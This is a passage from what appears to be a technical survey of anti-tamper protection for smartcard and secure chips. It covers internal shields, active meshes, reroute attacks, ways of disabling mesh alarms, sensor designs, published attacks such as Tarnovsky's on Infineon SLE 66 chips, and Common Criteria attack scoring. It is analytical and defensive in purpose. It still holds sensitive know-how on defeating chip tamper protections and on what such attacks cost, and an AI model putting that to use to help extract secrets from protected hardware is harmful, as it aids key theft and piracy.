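
The difficulty measures how hard it is for the attacker to set the other inputs so that the secret appears on the wire. For a wire that depends on *B* secret bits, the leakage is *B* / 2<sup>*B*−1</sup>. This is 1 for one bit but only 1/2 for four, because a wire that mixes many bits reveals little about each of them. In an AES unit with a 128-bit key, the researchers protected 384 wires.

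The software then looks for wires that can serve as the shield. These should carry no secrets, switch often and unpredictably, and be outside the attacker's control. They also can't be on the slowest paths in the circuit, since a detour there would slow the whole chip. In the AES unit, 136 wires met these conditions, and the researchers used 64 of them.

Finally, the software gathers the gates that handle the secret into a rectangle and keeps their wires in the lowest four layers. The shield wires cross the rectangle in layer 6, and the comparator and the reference copies of the shield signals are underneath.

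Wang and colleagues tested the method on layouts of the AES unit and a unit for the older DES cipher. Without a shield, about 80% of the secret wires' area was exposed. With their shield, the exposed area fell to zero for aspect ratios below 5, and the shield added less than 3% to each circuit's area, power and delay. A conventional mesh in the top layer reduced the exposed area only to about 40%.

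At an aspect ratio of 10, however, a single-layer internal shield left up to 5% of the area exposed, and a two-layer shield left up to 2%. Even two layers completely covered only 50 to 60% of the secret wires. The researchers' claim of full protection therefore holds only against machines much less capable than the state of the art.

They argue that partial protection is still valuable for a long key, because the attacker has to guess the bits they can't read. If half of a 128-bit key is missing, there are 2<sup>64</sup> possibilities, or about 18 billion billion. But an attacker may be able to calculate missing key bits from values that appear partway through the encryption. The scoring method doesn't identify the wires that carry these values, so the designer has to add them to the list by hand.

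The earlier paper reported 90% less exposed area for about 5% more chip area. That reduction applies to an aspect ratio of 1, where the hole is as wide as it is deep, and no serious attacker would use a machine limited to that ratio. At the highest aspect ratio tested, the reduction was 78% for AES and 55% for DES. The shield for DES also increased power use by 15% and wiring by 40%. Part of the improvement in the later paper probably comes from a change in assumptions, since the earlier paper treated an attack as detectable only if it cut a shield wire completely.

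Researchers later extended the method under the name iPROBE. In *iPROBE-O*, Gao and Forte used crossed shield wires to protect against tilted holes, and calculated reductions in exposed area of up to 80%. The shields added less than 3% to area and delay, but power rose by up to 14% for the AES unit, and the wiring grew by up to 27%. The designers had to leave a strip of space around the protected block to fit the additional wires.

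*iPROBE* adds a second shield below the secret wires to protect them from attacks through the back of the chip. Each shield leaves less room for the other. For a target in metal 4, adding a back shield in layer 2 lowered the limit of a front shield in layer 6 from 3.6 to 1.65.

In the same work, the researchers had a chip made in a 65-nanometre process with two AES units, one ordinary and one shielded. They used a focused ion beam to probe the same wires in both from the front, then compared electron microscope images of the holes with the layout. They found that the shielded unit had less exposed area. This supports the calculations, but a test of one chip design can't confirm the percentages for other processes.

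A method with less overhead needs no comparator. In *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure*, Eslami, Johara and colleagues (2025) use software that moves secret wires into lower layers, then widens the ordinary wires above them until there is no more room. They applied it to layouts of twelve circuits from a 2022 design contest, in a 45-nanometre process. A combined score for power, speed, area and wiring quality worsened by at most 0.64%.

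The benefit varied much more than the overhead. The contest's score for exposed wires and gates improved by 25% for one AES circuit, but by less than 1% for a unit that runs the CAST cipher. The overhead also stayed low on a larger layout with 64 small processors, only one of which held secrets. Total power rose by 0.2%, and the area hardly changed. Nothing monitors the widened wires, so an attacker who cuts one sets off no alarm, although the circuit may stop working.

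## Rerouting the mesh and disabling its alarm

An attacker whose machine can't dig a hole narrow enough to fit between the mesh wires can widen the gap between them. In a reroute attack, the attacker joins two points of a mesh wire by a new path and removes the stretch between them. In a version Kömmerling and Kuhn described in 1999, the attacker etches a large window into the mesh, then reconnects the loose ends around it with deposited metal. An attacker can instead disable the alarm behind the mesh.

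### How a detour keeps the mesh working

Metal conducts so well that any two points on the same wire have almost exactly the same voltage (they are equipotential). If an attacker links two of these points, the link also carries the signal, so the attacker can cut out the wire between them without interrupting the signal. The comparator checks only the far end, where every bit still arrives correctly.

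The hole no longer has to fit between the mesh wires, so an older or cheaper machine can make it. In the earlier example of a mesh with a pitch of 0.6 micrometres and a target 2 micrometres below it, the gaps were too narrow for machines with aspect ratios up to about 14. A window three pitches wide is 1.8 micrometres across, wide enough for a machine with an aspect ratio of little more than 1.

The link changes the length of the wire, and with it the capacitance and delay that a passive shield measures. In a talk on their mesh, Briais and colleagues listed this as an advantage of passive shields, because the attacker has to keep the capacitance constant. But the change can be very small. A serpentine with a pitch of 1 micrometre needs a metre of wire to cover 1 square millimetre, and opening a small window removes at most a few millimetres from the signal's path. That is less than 1% of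 the length, well within the normal variation between chips. A passive check is more likely to detect the detour on a mesh of many short wires, where it is a larger share of each wire.

### The cost of opening a window

Wang, Shi and colleagues measure the effort a reroute attack takes by the number of vias the attacker must add and the total length of the new traces (strips of deposited metal). The table shows their figures for a window three pitches square.

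| Mesh | New connections | Growth with the width of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Serpentine | 2 traces, 2 pitches in total | linear |
| Parallel lines, one layer | 3 traces, 14 pitches in total, and 6 vias | quadratic |
| Two layers | about 5 times the trace length of one parallel layer | quadratic |

In a serpentine mesh, the window cuts neighbouring runs of the same wire. The wire's turns connect some of the loose ends, so two links, each one pitch long, are enough to complete the path. If the attacker can't deposit the links in the same layer as the mesh, each link also needs a via at each end.

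Parallel lines carry different signals, so each severed line needs its own detour around the window. The total of 14 pitches matches the shortest routes, which are 4 pitches for each outer line and 6 for the middle one. But the middle detour would then run on top of one of the others at the edge of the window. Going around that one takes 10 pitches, which brings the total to 18. This may be why *Detour-RS* (Gao, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) gives 18 pitches for the same window.

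For a window *n* pitches wide, the attacker has to reroute about *n* parallel lines, each with a detour at least *n* pitches long, so the total length is at least *n*². On a serpentine, a wider window needs more links, but each is only one pitch long, so the total grows in proportion to *n*. A window 30 pitches wide would take at least 900 pitches of new trace on parallel lines, but no more than about 30 on a serpentine.

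To open the same small window in the lower layer of a two-layer mesh, the attacker first has to open one six pitches square in the upper layer, presumably to make room for the detours underneath. The length of trace needed grows with the square of the window's width, so the upper window takes about four times as much trace as a window three pitches wide. Adding the lower window brings the total to about five times as much.

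### Which wires are cheapest to reach

The difficulty of a bypass attack depends on how well other wires cover the target, while the difficulty of a reroute attack depends on how many mesh wires the attacker has to move. A small target has fewer mesh wires above it, so it is easier to reach by rerouting. In the test by Wang, Shi and colleagues, this reversed the order of difficulty. The encryption key wires were the hardest target to reach through the gaps but the easiest by rerouting, and the data bus was the opposite.

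These estimates assumed that every mesh wire was in its planned place. On a real layout, some mesh wires have to go elsewhere for lack of space. The attacker also has to reroute the ordinary wires above the target, or the chip may stop working. Gao and colleagues wrote software that looks for the shortest detours on an actual layout and accounts for both effects. They applied it to the same chip design, with the following results.

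| Mesh | Vias to reach 128 key wires | Vias to reach 32 bus lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 2,002 |
| Layer 6 | 640 | 2,398 |
| Layers 6 and 8, shifted | 906 | 3,732 |
| Layers 6 and 7, crossed | 1,232 | 4,770 |

Much of the mesh's overhead is in the ordinary wiring. A single-layer mesh increases the number of vias by about two thirds for the key wires but only a fifth for the bus. The crossed mesh, which also resisted bypass attacks best, more than triples the number for the key wires.

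An attacker who wants to reach several wires also has to keep the edits for one from interfering with the edits for another. In one example, two openings would have collided, and moving the second lengthened its new traces from 1.9 to 3.2 micrometres. Gao and colleagues found that avoiding such collisions can add nearly 50% to the total trace length.

The figures for the bus are probably too high. With a single-layer mesh, they come to about 75 vias per bus line, compared with 5 per key wire, because a long line passes under many mesh wires. But an attacker needs only one small opening over each line, which should take about as much work on a long wire as on a short one.

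Gao and colleagues also estimated how long the attacker's machine would spend milling. With the crossed mesh, it would take about two and a half minutes for the key wires and 17 minutes for the bus. These estimates leave out the time needed to deposit metal and move between positions, which the researchers plan to add.

The number of steps may matter more than the time they take, because one bad connection can set off the alarm. If each via had a 99.9% chance of success, an attacker would complete 640 vias without a failure about 53% of the time, and 1,232 vias about 29% of the time. At 99%, the attacker would almost never complete even 640. The attacker can improve these odds by reading only part of the key and guessing the rest, or by dividing the work among several chips if they all hold the same key.

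### A mesh that is hard to read

To plan a detour, an attacker has to know which pieces of metal belong to the same wire. On a regular mesh, this is often visible under a microscope. Briais and colleagues designed their mesh to make these connections as hard as possible to see.

Their method starts with a grid of points in the top two metal layers. Software finds a closed path that passes through every point exactly once, called a Hamiltonian circuit, then cuts it into segments that each carry their own random bits. Because the path winds across the whole grid, a small patch of the mesh can contain pieces of many segments. The software has to find the whole path before cutting it. If it drew separate loops one at a time, an early loop might split the remaining grid into isolated parts.

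A two-layer grid always has a path that passes through every point once and returns to its start. If the points are coloured alternately black and white, as on a chessboard, every step changes the colour, so such a path must have an even number of points. Two identical layers always have an even total. The path can run back and forth to fill the first layer, then cross to the second and retrace the same route back to the start.

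The hard part is making the path irregular. Existing software could find paths through several thousand points, but the results were not intricate enough. Briais and colleagues therefore start with the back-and-forth path and scramble it. Their program picks a place where two stretches of the path run side by side and swaps their connections, which splits the path into two loops. A second swap elsewhere rejoins the loops in a new order. The program repeats this until it finds no more swaps that make the path less regular.

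They measure irregularity by the entropy of the path's directions:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*d*) log₂ *P*(*d*),

where *P*(*d*) is the share of steps in direction *d*, which can be along the chip, across it or between the two layers. A path with all its steps in one direction would score 0. If each direction had a third of the steps, the path would score log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, which is the maximum. In a small single-layer example, the back-and-forth path had 68 of its 78 steps in the same direction and scored 0.55.

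The researchers generated meshes for three circuits that are common in smartcards:

| Circuit | Area (square micrometres) | Grid points | Time | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128-bit key register | 10,000 | 17,200 | 1 h 45 min | 1.574 |
| 1 kB read-only memory | 15,000 | 25,760 | 2 h 43 min | 1.564 |
| DES encryption unit | 21,000 | 33,792 | 3 h 54 min | 1.554 |

These times are for an unoptimised script, and the researchers expected that a better program could be about a hundred times faster. Even four hours matters little, since the designer generates the mesh only once per chip design. Several smaller meshes placed side by side can cover a larger area.

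The circuitry that drives the mesh adds more overhead. In their talk, Briais and colleagues reported that the control logic for 4,000 segments took up 3,607 slices (blocks of configurable logic) on an FPGA. A complete cryptographic system with a 32-bit processor used 13,244 slices, so the mesh control would add more than a quarter to that total.

A mesh with high entropy can still be easy for an attacker to trace. For example, a path that repeats one simple pattern, with equal numbers of steps in each direction, would have close to the maximum entropy.

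Briais and colleagues also admit that their method only makes the wires harder to identify. Against an attacker who already knows the layout, a random mesh is no better than a regular one. They accept that this could be called security by obscurity, but note that Common Criteria evaluators consider how hard the wires are to identify. That is a good reason to expect a better rating, but weaker evidence that a chip sold in the millions is secure, because every chip of the same design has the same mesh. An attacker only has to trace it once, and can do so on the chip they strip to map the circuit.

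To drill through a window ten pitches square, an attacker only has to know which of the severed wire ends around it belong together, and the pieces of wire inside the window show this. The researchers argue that the attacker would have to trace nearly the whole mesh, which seems to overstate the difficulty. Random routing may still slow the attacker, because the detours are less uniform and more likely to cross.

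A mesh that changed its connections while the chip was running would be harder to trace. Briais and colleagues suggest letting a variable setting decide where the path divides into segments, so that pictures of the wires no longer show which pieces carry the same signal, but they left this for future work.

### Disabling the alarm

The comparator gives a single result, alarm or no alarm, however intricate the mesh is. An attacker who can force that result to "no alarm" can then cut the mesh anywhere.

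Wang, Shi and colleagues describe the cost of an attack as a sum over its stages. If *t*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the time that technique *j* takes at stage *i*, the whole attack takes

*T* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> min<sub>*j*</sub> *t*<sub>*ij*</sub>,

because the attacker uses the quickest technique available at each stage. To reach a target wire, they can bypass the mesh, reroute it, disable it or come in through the back of the chip. A denser mesh makes the first two options slower. Once both take longer than disabling the alarm, making the mesh denser still doesn't add any protection.

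The published estimates don't show where this point lies. Wang, Shi and colleagues leave it to later research to estimate the work needed to disable a shield, and Gao and colleagues do the same for editing the wires that detect tampering and respond to it. Their figures for rerouting are therefore upper limits on the work an attacker has to do.

An attacker has to get through the mesh to reach an alarm circuit beneath it, but may need only one or two openings, rather than one for every bit of the key. Cutting a wire also takes a narrower hole than reading it, so a mesh that prevents probing may still let an attacker cut the alarm wire. The designer can make this harder by treating a missing signal as an alarm, so that the attacker also has to supply a false "all clear".

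*Robust Secure Shield Architecture for Detection and Protection Against Invasive Attacks* warns that circuit edits can easily cripple a shield's detection circuits, but describes shields based on a block cipher as strong protection against such edits. This is plausible for edits to the mesh, where the attacker would have to forge an encrypted signal, but it is less clear how the cipher would protect the wire that carries the comparator's result. The paper also notes that a cipher-based shield can't detect the extra capacitance of a probe, and proposes a design that covers both circuit edits and probing.

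*Understanding anti tamper technology part 3*, an article by Rambus, which sells security technology for chips, is more pessimistic. It describes ion-beam editing as just another processing step after manufacture, one that lets an attacker reconnect wires and deactivate any alarm on the chip. Rambus was researching tamper-evident physically unclonable functions as an alternative. If a chip derives its key from the physical properties of the metal that covers it, damage to the metal also changes the key, and there is no separate alarm to disable. However, the chip must still produce the same key when its temperature changes or its wires age, and this need for tolerance also weakens passive shields.

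On some early products, the attacker didn't have to disable the alarm. Kömmerling and Kuhn found that a break in the mesh only set a flag in a status register, leaving the card's software to erase the memory. But a common way to read out a card was to damage the circuit that decodes the processor's instructions, so that the processor stepped through the memory and put each value on the bus. This also kept the software from running properly, so it couldn't be relied on to check the flag. Kömmerling and Kuhn considered this reliance on software the most serious flaw in the meshes of the time, and recommended that the alarm trigger a countermeasure immediately.

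### Sensors that the chip needs in order to start

A chip's sensors are harder to disable if the chip cannot start without them. Kömmerling and Kuhn designed a circuit that works this way for a low-frequency detector, which stops the chip if its clock runs too slowly. Attackers slow the clock to make the signals inside the chip easier to observe. They can disable an ordinary detector by cutting just one small timing element.

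In their design, the detector has to trip during every reset:

1. The external reset signal doesn't reach the processor directly. It only switches on a divider that slows the clock.
2. The detector senses the slow clock and trips.
3. The tripped detector resets the processor.
4. The reset switches the divider off, and the chip starts normally.

If the detector no longer works, the third step never happens, and the processor is designed not to run without a proper reset. Kömmerling and Kuhn judged that an attacker would need many edits to get the chip running without the detector, though they gave no figure. They recommended building other sensors into the chip's normal operation in the same way, because attackers can otherwise cut the sensors' signal or power connections.

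The same idea could apply to a mesh. At each start, the chip could send a deliberately wrong bit to the comparator and continue only if the alarm went off. If an attacker had tied the alarm wire to "no alarm", the chip wouldn't start. To get around the test, the attacker would have to produce an alarm at the right moment and suppress it afterwards, which takes more than one new connection.

A start-up test can't catch a sensor that fails later. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) aged an FPGA with heat and a raised supply voltage while recording its built-in temperature sensor. After 36 hours, the sensor returned only zeros, the code for −273.15 °C. They observed no alarm, although they note that a low reading would not necessarily trigger an alarm meant for high temperatures. They recommend separate health checks that detect impossible readings and readings that have stopped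 updating, so that the chip doesn't depend on a broken sensor to report its own failure.

### Erasing secrets takes power

A working alarm must still trigger a response that finishes before the attacker gets what they want. Cetin and colleagues therefore argue that designers should test the whole path from the sensor to the erased memory. If the circuit that clears the memory waits for the next clock tick, an attacker who stops the clock also stops the erasure, as recent attacks have done by suddenly lowering the supply voltage or cooling the chip. One remedy is an asynchronous response, which clears the registers without a clock. But the sensor and the alarm wire must also work without the clock, and all of them still need power.

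A smartcard has no battery, so it cannot respond if an attacker cuts and repairs the mesh or disconnects the erasure circuit while the power is off. A self-testing sensor may keep the card from starting afterwards, but the keys are still in memory.

A battery removes this safe period. It also lets the designer store the keys in static RAM, which loses its contents without power, so disconnecting the battery normally erases the keys. Kömmerling and Kuhn give the DS1954, a small security processor with a mesh, as an example. The drawbacks are that the keys last only as long as the battery and that a false alarm destroys them.

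*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers tamper protection for AI accelerators, discusses responses that destroy the chip instead of just erasing a key. One is a voltage surge that permanently damages its circuits. Another uses antifuses, tiny elements that start as insulators and become permanent conductors when the chip applies enough voltage. The designer would scatter thousands or millions of them through the accelerator and make it work only with a certain pattern, so that setting them off at random would ruin it. The antifuses have to be part of the original design, so they can't be added to existing accelerators.

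Destroying the chip is a good response to an attacker who wants the accelerator's computing power. It is less useful against one who only wants a key, because a chip that no longer works may still have the key in its memory. Both the surge and the antifuses also need power when the alarm goes off, so unless the accelerator has a battery or other reserve power, an attacker could disconnect them while it is switched off.

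## Published attacks on shielded chips, and what they cost

The most detailed public accounts of attacks on chips with a mesh date from 1999 and 2010. Both concern smartcard chips, and only the 2010 account estimates the total cost. Later talks describe more thorough ways to remove a mesh but rarely name the product.

### Early flaws in the ST16SF48A

In 1999, the STMicroelectronics ST16SF48A was one of the few smartcard processors with a mesh. Kömmerling and Kuhn found that an unneeded extension of its memory bus ran several micrometres past the edge of the mesh, where an attacker could probe the bus without getting through the mesh.

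The mesh also had a flaw. Every second line was connected to the supply voltage or ground at one end and to nothing at the other. Some of these lines carried power to the circuit below, but others had no function, so an attacker could cut those with a laser and reach the bus underneath without breaking the monitored wire.

Neither flaw required a focused ion beam to exploit. Kömmerling and Kuhn put the price of a complete probing workstation at tens of thousands of dollars, with high-end versions above $100,000, and a new laser cutter in roughly the same range. They thought a patient attacker could buy the tools second-hand for less than $10,000.

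For a mesh without such mistakes, they show a bypass hole between two mesh lines on an unnamed chip, and say that making contact through three or more metal layers was no problem. They don't say how many hours these attacks took or how many chips were ruined, and they include no reply from STMicroelectronics.

They also report that pirates had reverse-engineered almost every type of smartcard processor used in European pay-TV since about 1994. This is weak evidence about meshes, since most of those processors didn't have one.

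### Tarnovsky's attack on an Infineon chip

Christopher Tarnovsky worked for ten years at NDS, a pay-TV security company, and then ran Flylogic, a small chip-analysis firm whose posts are now on IOActive's site. In *What The Hell Is Inside There?* (2009), he divided smartcard chips into two generations. The older chips were easy to probe, but most of the newer ones were "quite secure", and an attacker had to edit them with an ion beam before probing. He put Infineon's SLE 66 chips with the suffix P or PE in the newer group.

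In February 2010, at the Black Hat security conference near Washington, he explained how he had broken into one of them. Infineon based its Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores encryption keys for a PC, on the same design. Accounts of the attack disagree on three points.

Sources disagree about which Infineon model Tarnovsky opened. His slides, *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (2010), don't name it. William Jackson, in Redmondmag's *Black Hat*, called it the SLE 66PE family, while Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, called it the SLE 66 CL PE. Security Magazine (2010) printed "SLE 66 CL PC", which is probably a slip. Wang, Forte and colleagues (2017) gave the model as the SLE 66CX680P/PE. Tarnovsky's own company settled the family in IOActive's *Blackhat TPM Talk Follow-up* (2011), which refers to the SLE66PE series. That matches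 Infineon's product brief, which lists the SLE66CXxxPE family as the basis of the TPM. Which member of the family he opened remains uncertain, and he may well have opened several.

The accounts also differ on how long the attack took. Redmondmag reported six months and Wilson about nine. Six months is better supported, because the company's follow-up breaks it down. Four months went on obstacles that anyone would meet on a chip with features below 200 nanometres, such as running the chip inside the ion-beam machine, cutting metal without causing short circuits, and attaching probes whose electrical load didn't disturb the signals. About two went on analysing this particular chip. Wilson's nine may include time when Tarnovsky was working on other things.

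Finally, the accounts disagree about how Tarnovsky got past the mesh. Robertson (2010) wrote in *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* that Tarnovsky used rust remover to help take off the layers of mesh wiring. According to Wilson, Tarnovsky reached the data bus without disturbing the mesh. Redmondmag reported that he mapped the mesh circuits and worked out how to bridge them so that he could punch holes 3 micrometres across.

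These accounts probably describe different chips. Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk for pennies apiece and stripped some layer by layer to photograph the circuit, which would explain the rust remover. On the chips he wanted to read, the mesh had to keep working, so he rerouted it. His slides support this, saying that getting past a mesh "most likely requires FIB edits". Wilson's "without disturbing" makes sense if it means that the chip didn't detect the tampering.

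### What he obtained, and what it cost

Tarnovsky attacked the processor core. The chip encrypted its memories, but the core had to decrypt each instruction before executing it, so he probed the bus that carried the decrypted values. He told Redmondmag that he had read almost all of the code from a TPM chip and copied data from licensing chips used in products such as the Xbox 360. He said he could get at all the keys and secrets on the chips. According to Robertson, he still had to find a way around traps in the chip's software, which he described as a "huge problem".

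Redmondmag put the commercial cost of the reverse engineering at about $200,000. Tarnovsky said that once he had worked out the technique, he could get into another chip in six or seven hours. Wilson gives a price of $350 an hour for microscope time, presumably on the ion-beam machine, so the machine time for each further chip would cost $2,100 to $2,450. Over 100 chips, the total would average a little over $4,000 per chip, not counting the operator's pay for the later chips.

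He went through many chips and many needles, but there is no published count. With chips this cheap, the count hardly affected the cost.

Tarnovsky's later attacks should also have been cheaper to develop. The company said the techniques from the first four months applied to all chips with features below 200 nanometres, including families from Atmel, NXP and STMicroelectronics. But Robertson reports that Tarnovsky couldn't be sure the attack would work on other makers' TPMs.

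### Infineon's reply

Tarnovsky said that Infineon first told him the attack was impossible, then went quiet when he sent a video and some of the extracted code. But Infineon told Robertson that it had known during testing that this type of attack was possible, and that independent tests had found it required too much skill to affect many users. Joerg Borchert, the head of its chip card and security division in the United States, called the risk manageable because "you are just attacking one computer." The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the TPM standard, said the attack would be extremely difficult to replicate in the real world, and that it had never claimed physical attacks were impossible.

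Borchert's argument holds for a TPM whose keys protect a single PC, but is weaker for the same chip family in satellite TV equipment or game accessories.

Infineon's next family, the SLE 78, addressed the weakness that Tarnovsky had used. According to Silicon Trust's *German BSI certifies Infineon's Integrity Guard security technology and SLE78 family* (2010), data stays encrypted along the whole path, even while the processor computes with it. A probe on the bus would pick up only encrypted values. BSI certified the family in June 2010 after several months of tests, so Infineon must have designed the chip before Tarnovsky's talk.

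### How two makers' meshes compared

Twelve days after the talk, Flylogic published its comparison of the Infineon and STMicroelectronics meshes. It left the verdict to readers but called the answer "pretty obvious", presumably in Infineon's favour. The Infineon mesh's 20 circuits gave an attacker more to reroute than a single sense line did. IOActive also notes that an attacker could usually remove the ground strips in the STMicroelectronics mesh without penalty. Kömmerling and Kuhn had pointed out much the same weakness eleven years earlier.

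A mistake set an attacker back more on the STMicroelectronics chip, which erased its non-volatile memory if its sense line ever dropped to a logic 0 while the chip had power. The Infineon chip imposed no permanent penalty for powering it up with a badly repaired mesh, so an attacker could correct the repair and try again. The 2011 follow-up lists this lack of a penalty among the Infineon chip's weaknesses, along with a very modular layout and a design dating from about 1998.

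STMicroelectronics had made its penalties harsher over time. Tarnovsky (2008), in *Security Failures In Secure Devices*, describes four generations of its mesh:

| Generation | Design | Result of a break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grounded metal sheet with holes | None |
| 2 | Sense line tied to the supply voltage | The processor stops |
| 3 | Sense line tied to the supply voltage | The chip erases its memory |
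| 4 | Sense line driven by a circuit on the far side of the die | The chip erases its memory |

The wires hardly changed between the second and third generations, but the consequences of a failed attempt became much worse for an attacker with only one chip.

### Later public cases

Tarnovsky turned to an STMicroelectronics TPM in his 2012 DEF CON talk, *Attacking TPM Part 2*. By then, he and Nohl had also proposed, in *Reviving smart card analysis*, extracting a card's software by photographing its memory and reverse-engineering the circuits around it. The chip doesn't have to be running for this, so its mesh can't detect anything or set off an alarm.

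The French company Texplained, which specialises in invasive analysis, has presented several attacks. Thomas (2015) analysed a modern smartcard in *Advanced IC Reverse Engineering Techniques*. In a later talk on a secure element, a chip that stores keys inside a larger product, Thomas (2022) described fully deactivating the mesh, then extracting and descrambling the read-only memory. He assumed the attackers were companies that clone products.

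Some of the shield flaws shown in Texplained's pictures resemble those from 1999. *Reverse Engineering Techniques for Hardware Security Analysis*, a thesis at the Polytechnic University of Turin, reproduces one picture of a shield that leaves a large area of memory uncovered and another of an oval shield whose central section an attacker can remove.

The most detailed recent account of removing a mesh is *Integrated-Circuit Surgery* (2019) by John Walker, who had used ion beams for security analysis for 20 years. Walker doubted that cutting a small window in the mesh was much use, because the attacker has trouble lining up the hole with wires they can't see, and the new contact can easily touch the bridge that keeps the mesh working. He preferred to clear a larger area. On a serpentine mesh, the attacker can do this by bridging a long stretch of wire at once, between the points where it connects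 to the circuit below.

On a mesh of parallel lines, the attacker first has to match up the two ends of each line. In an example with sixteen lines, Walker cut them one at a time and watched which wire turned dark in the ion-beam image, as metal does when it loses its electrical connection. This weakens Briais and colleagues' argument for irregular meshes, because an attacker can match two ends electrically without tracing the wire between them. Walker names no product, time or cost, so it is hard to say how often the method succeeds.

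Public cases can show that someone with enough skill has beaten a given kind of mesh, but not how often attackers fail, because people rarely give talks about chips they couldn't open. Tarnovsky said in 2008 that hackers had compromised every standard secure chip made to date, but he was also selling chip analysis, and his claim includes chips without a mesh.

The best-documented attacks are on old chips. The SLE 66 design was about twelve years old at the time of the talk, and its TPM version had features of 220 nanometres, according to Infineon's brief. A newer chip with finer wires and encrypted processing could cost far more to attack. The shortage of public breaks since then is weak evidence that newer chips are safe, because pirates and intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep their attacks secret, and evaluators share detailed attack descriptions only through certification bodies.

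### How evaluators score an attack

Common Criteria evaluators rate the difficulty of an attack in points. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the rules for European certificates. ENISA lists a final version from December 2025 as the one that applies, and slides from the industry body GlobalPlatform (2026) show the same point thresholds in use in May 2026.

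The evaluators score the attack twice, once for identification and once for exploitation. Identification covers developing the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation covers repeating it on another chip, assuming a different attacker does this with written instructions from the first. The table gives the points for identification, then exploitation.

| Factor | Points (identification / exploitation) |
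|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0/0, under a day 1/3, under a week 2/4, under a month 3/6, over a month 5/8, over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5 |
| Samples | Under 10 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0, standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several bespoke types 7/8 |

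The most closely guarded design information also has its own level, worth 9 points for identification. Evaluators can add up to 9 more points if the attack relied on special test samples. They can give the score for over four months only if they can justify the estimate.

The total for the easiest successful attack determines which attackers the chip can resist. A total of 16 to 20 means the chip resists attackers with "basic" potential. The next levels are "enhanced-basic" at 21 to 24, "moderate" at 25 to 30 and "high" from 31. A chip with a total below 16 gets no rating.

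Tarnovsky's attack would score about 30 under these rules, assuming he used between 30 and 99 chips and a high-end ion-beam machine:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 (six months) | 3 (six or seven hours) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 4 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the chip | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Samples | 2 (30 to 99) | 0 (under 10) |
| Equipment | 5 (bespoke) | 6 (bespoke) |
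| Total | 17 | 13 |

A score of 30 is the top of the moderate range. If he had used more than 100 chips, or if the evaluators gave 6 points for the six months, the score would be 31, and the chip would count as resistant to attackers with high potential. With a cheaper ion-beam machine, which ENISA classes as specialised, the score would be 26.

Two months before the talk, Infineon (2009) had announced that its TPM had passed a Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4+, with resistance at the "moderate" level. The certificate does not cover more capable attackers, and a successful attack worth 26 to 30 points is compatible with it. Infineon's *Security Target for SLB9672_2.0 v15* (2025), for a current TPM, claims the same level of resistance, to attackers with moderate potential.

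The points can overstate how hard the equipment is to get. ENISA uses the purchase price as the main guide and generally counts anything over €200,000 as bespoke, even though attackers can rent an ion-beam machine by the hour. Evaluators may lower the class where rental is easy. A probing workstation already counts as specialised, so a high-end ion beam adds only 4 points over both phases.

Thomas claimed in 2015 that evaluators leave invasive attacks out of certification, mainly because these take so many resources. The current rules do require evaluators to consider physical attacks, including ion-beam edits, but not to carry out every one. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip to take about three person-months, half the time Tarnovsky spent. If evaluators don't finish an attack, they can estimate how long the rest would take, so the score for an attack that needs many resources may depend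 heavily on their judgement.

The score also depends on what the chip stores. If the first attack reveals a master key that all the chips share, the evaluators award no points for exploitation, because nobody has to open a second chip. Tarnovsky's attack would then score 17, and the same chip would resist only attackers with basic potential. But if each chip has its own key and the operator cancels it within days of a reported loss, ENISA considers an attack that takes a week impractical.

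## Sensors for light, ion beams and probes

A mesh detects an attack only if the attack disturbs its wires, which a careful attacker can avoid. Designers can therefore add sensors for other physical effects of an attack. Light reaches the die once the package is open, a laser drives current through the silicon and heats it, an ion beam leaves charge on the surface, and a probe slows signals on the wire it touches.

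### Light on the die

The simplest of these sensors is a photodiode, a junction in the silicon that produces a current when light falls on it. The light frees electrons, and the electric field at the junction sweeps them to one side. The die is dark inside an intact package, so only a weak leakage current flows. A circuit raises the alarm when the current exceeds a threshold. Leakage rises with temperature, so the designer has to set the threshold high enough that a hot chip doesn't cause a false alarm.

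A smartcard's light sensor has no power while an attacker dissolves the package or edits the chip with an ion beam, so it can't detect either step. The attacker needs light to place probes under a microscope, but can do that before switching the chip on, then turn off the lamp. If they need light while the chip is running, they can cover the photodiode with something opaque or cut the wire that carries its signal.

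Kömmerling and Kuhn concluded in 1999 that light sensors in smartcards had proved "of little use" because attackers could easily bypass them. They said the same of depassivation sensors, which check that the passivation is still in place. A security module with a battery, however, can keep a light sensor working all the time, so an attacker would have to open the package in the dark.

A photodiode is also a poor way to detect that someone has exposed the back of a flip-chip, because it lies at the far side of the die and the silicon in between absorbs most visible light. *BackMon*, by Mosavirik and Tajik, instead detects the removal of the heat sink through a change in the impedance of the wiring that delivers power. A circuit on the chip measures this impedance by drawing current at a series of frequencies and measuring how far the supply voltage drops at each one. The heat sink has no electrical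 connection to the wiring, but it affects the electromagnetic field around the wiring, so removing the heat sink changes the impedance at some frequencies. The chip compares the result with measurements from a trusted site, taken at several temperatures.

Mosavirik and Tajik tested this on a 16-nanometre AMD chip by removing the cooling parts one at a time, and detected the tampering from the measurements. The method works only while the chip has power. But an attacker working through the back usually has to keep the silicon exposed while the chip runs, so removing the heat sink with the power off doesn't avoid the check. According to their paper, no countermeasure for the back was commercially available.

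### Current and heat from a laser

A laser pulse frees electrons where it hits the silicon, and the resulting current can flip a bit. An attacker can use this to skip a security check or to make a cipher produce a wrong result. Comparing the wrong result with the correct one may reveal the key.

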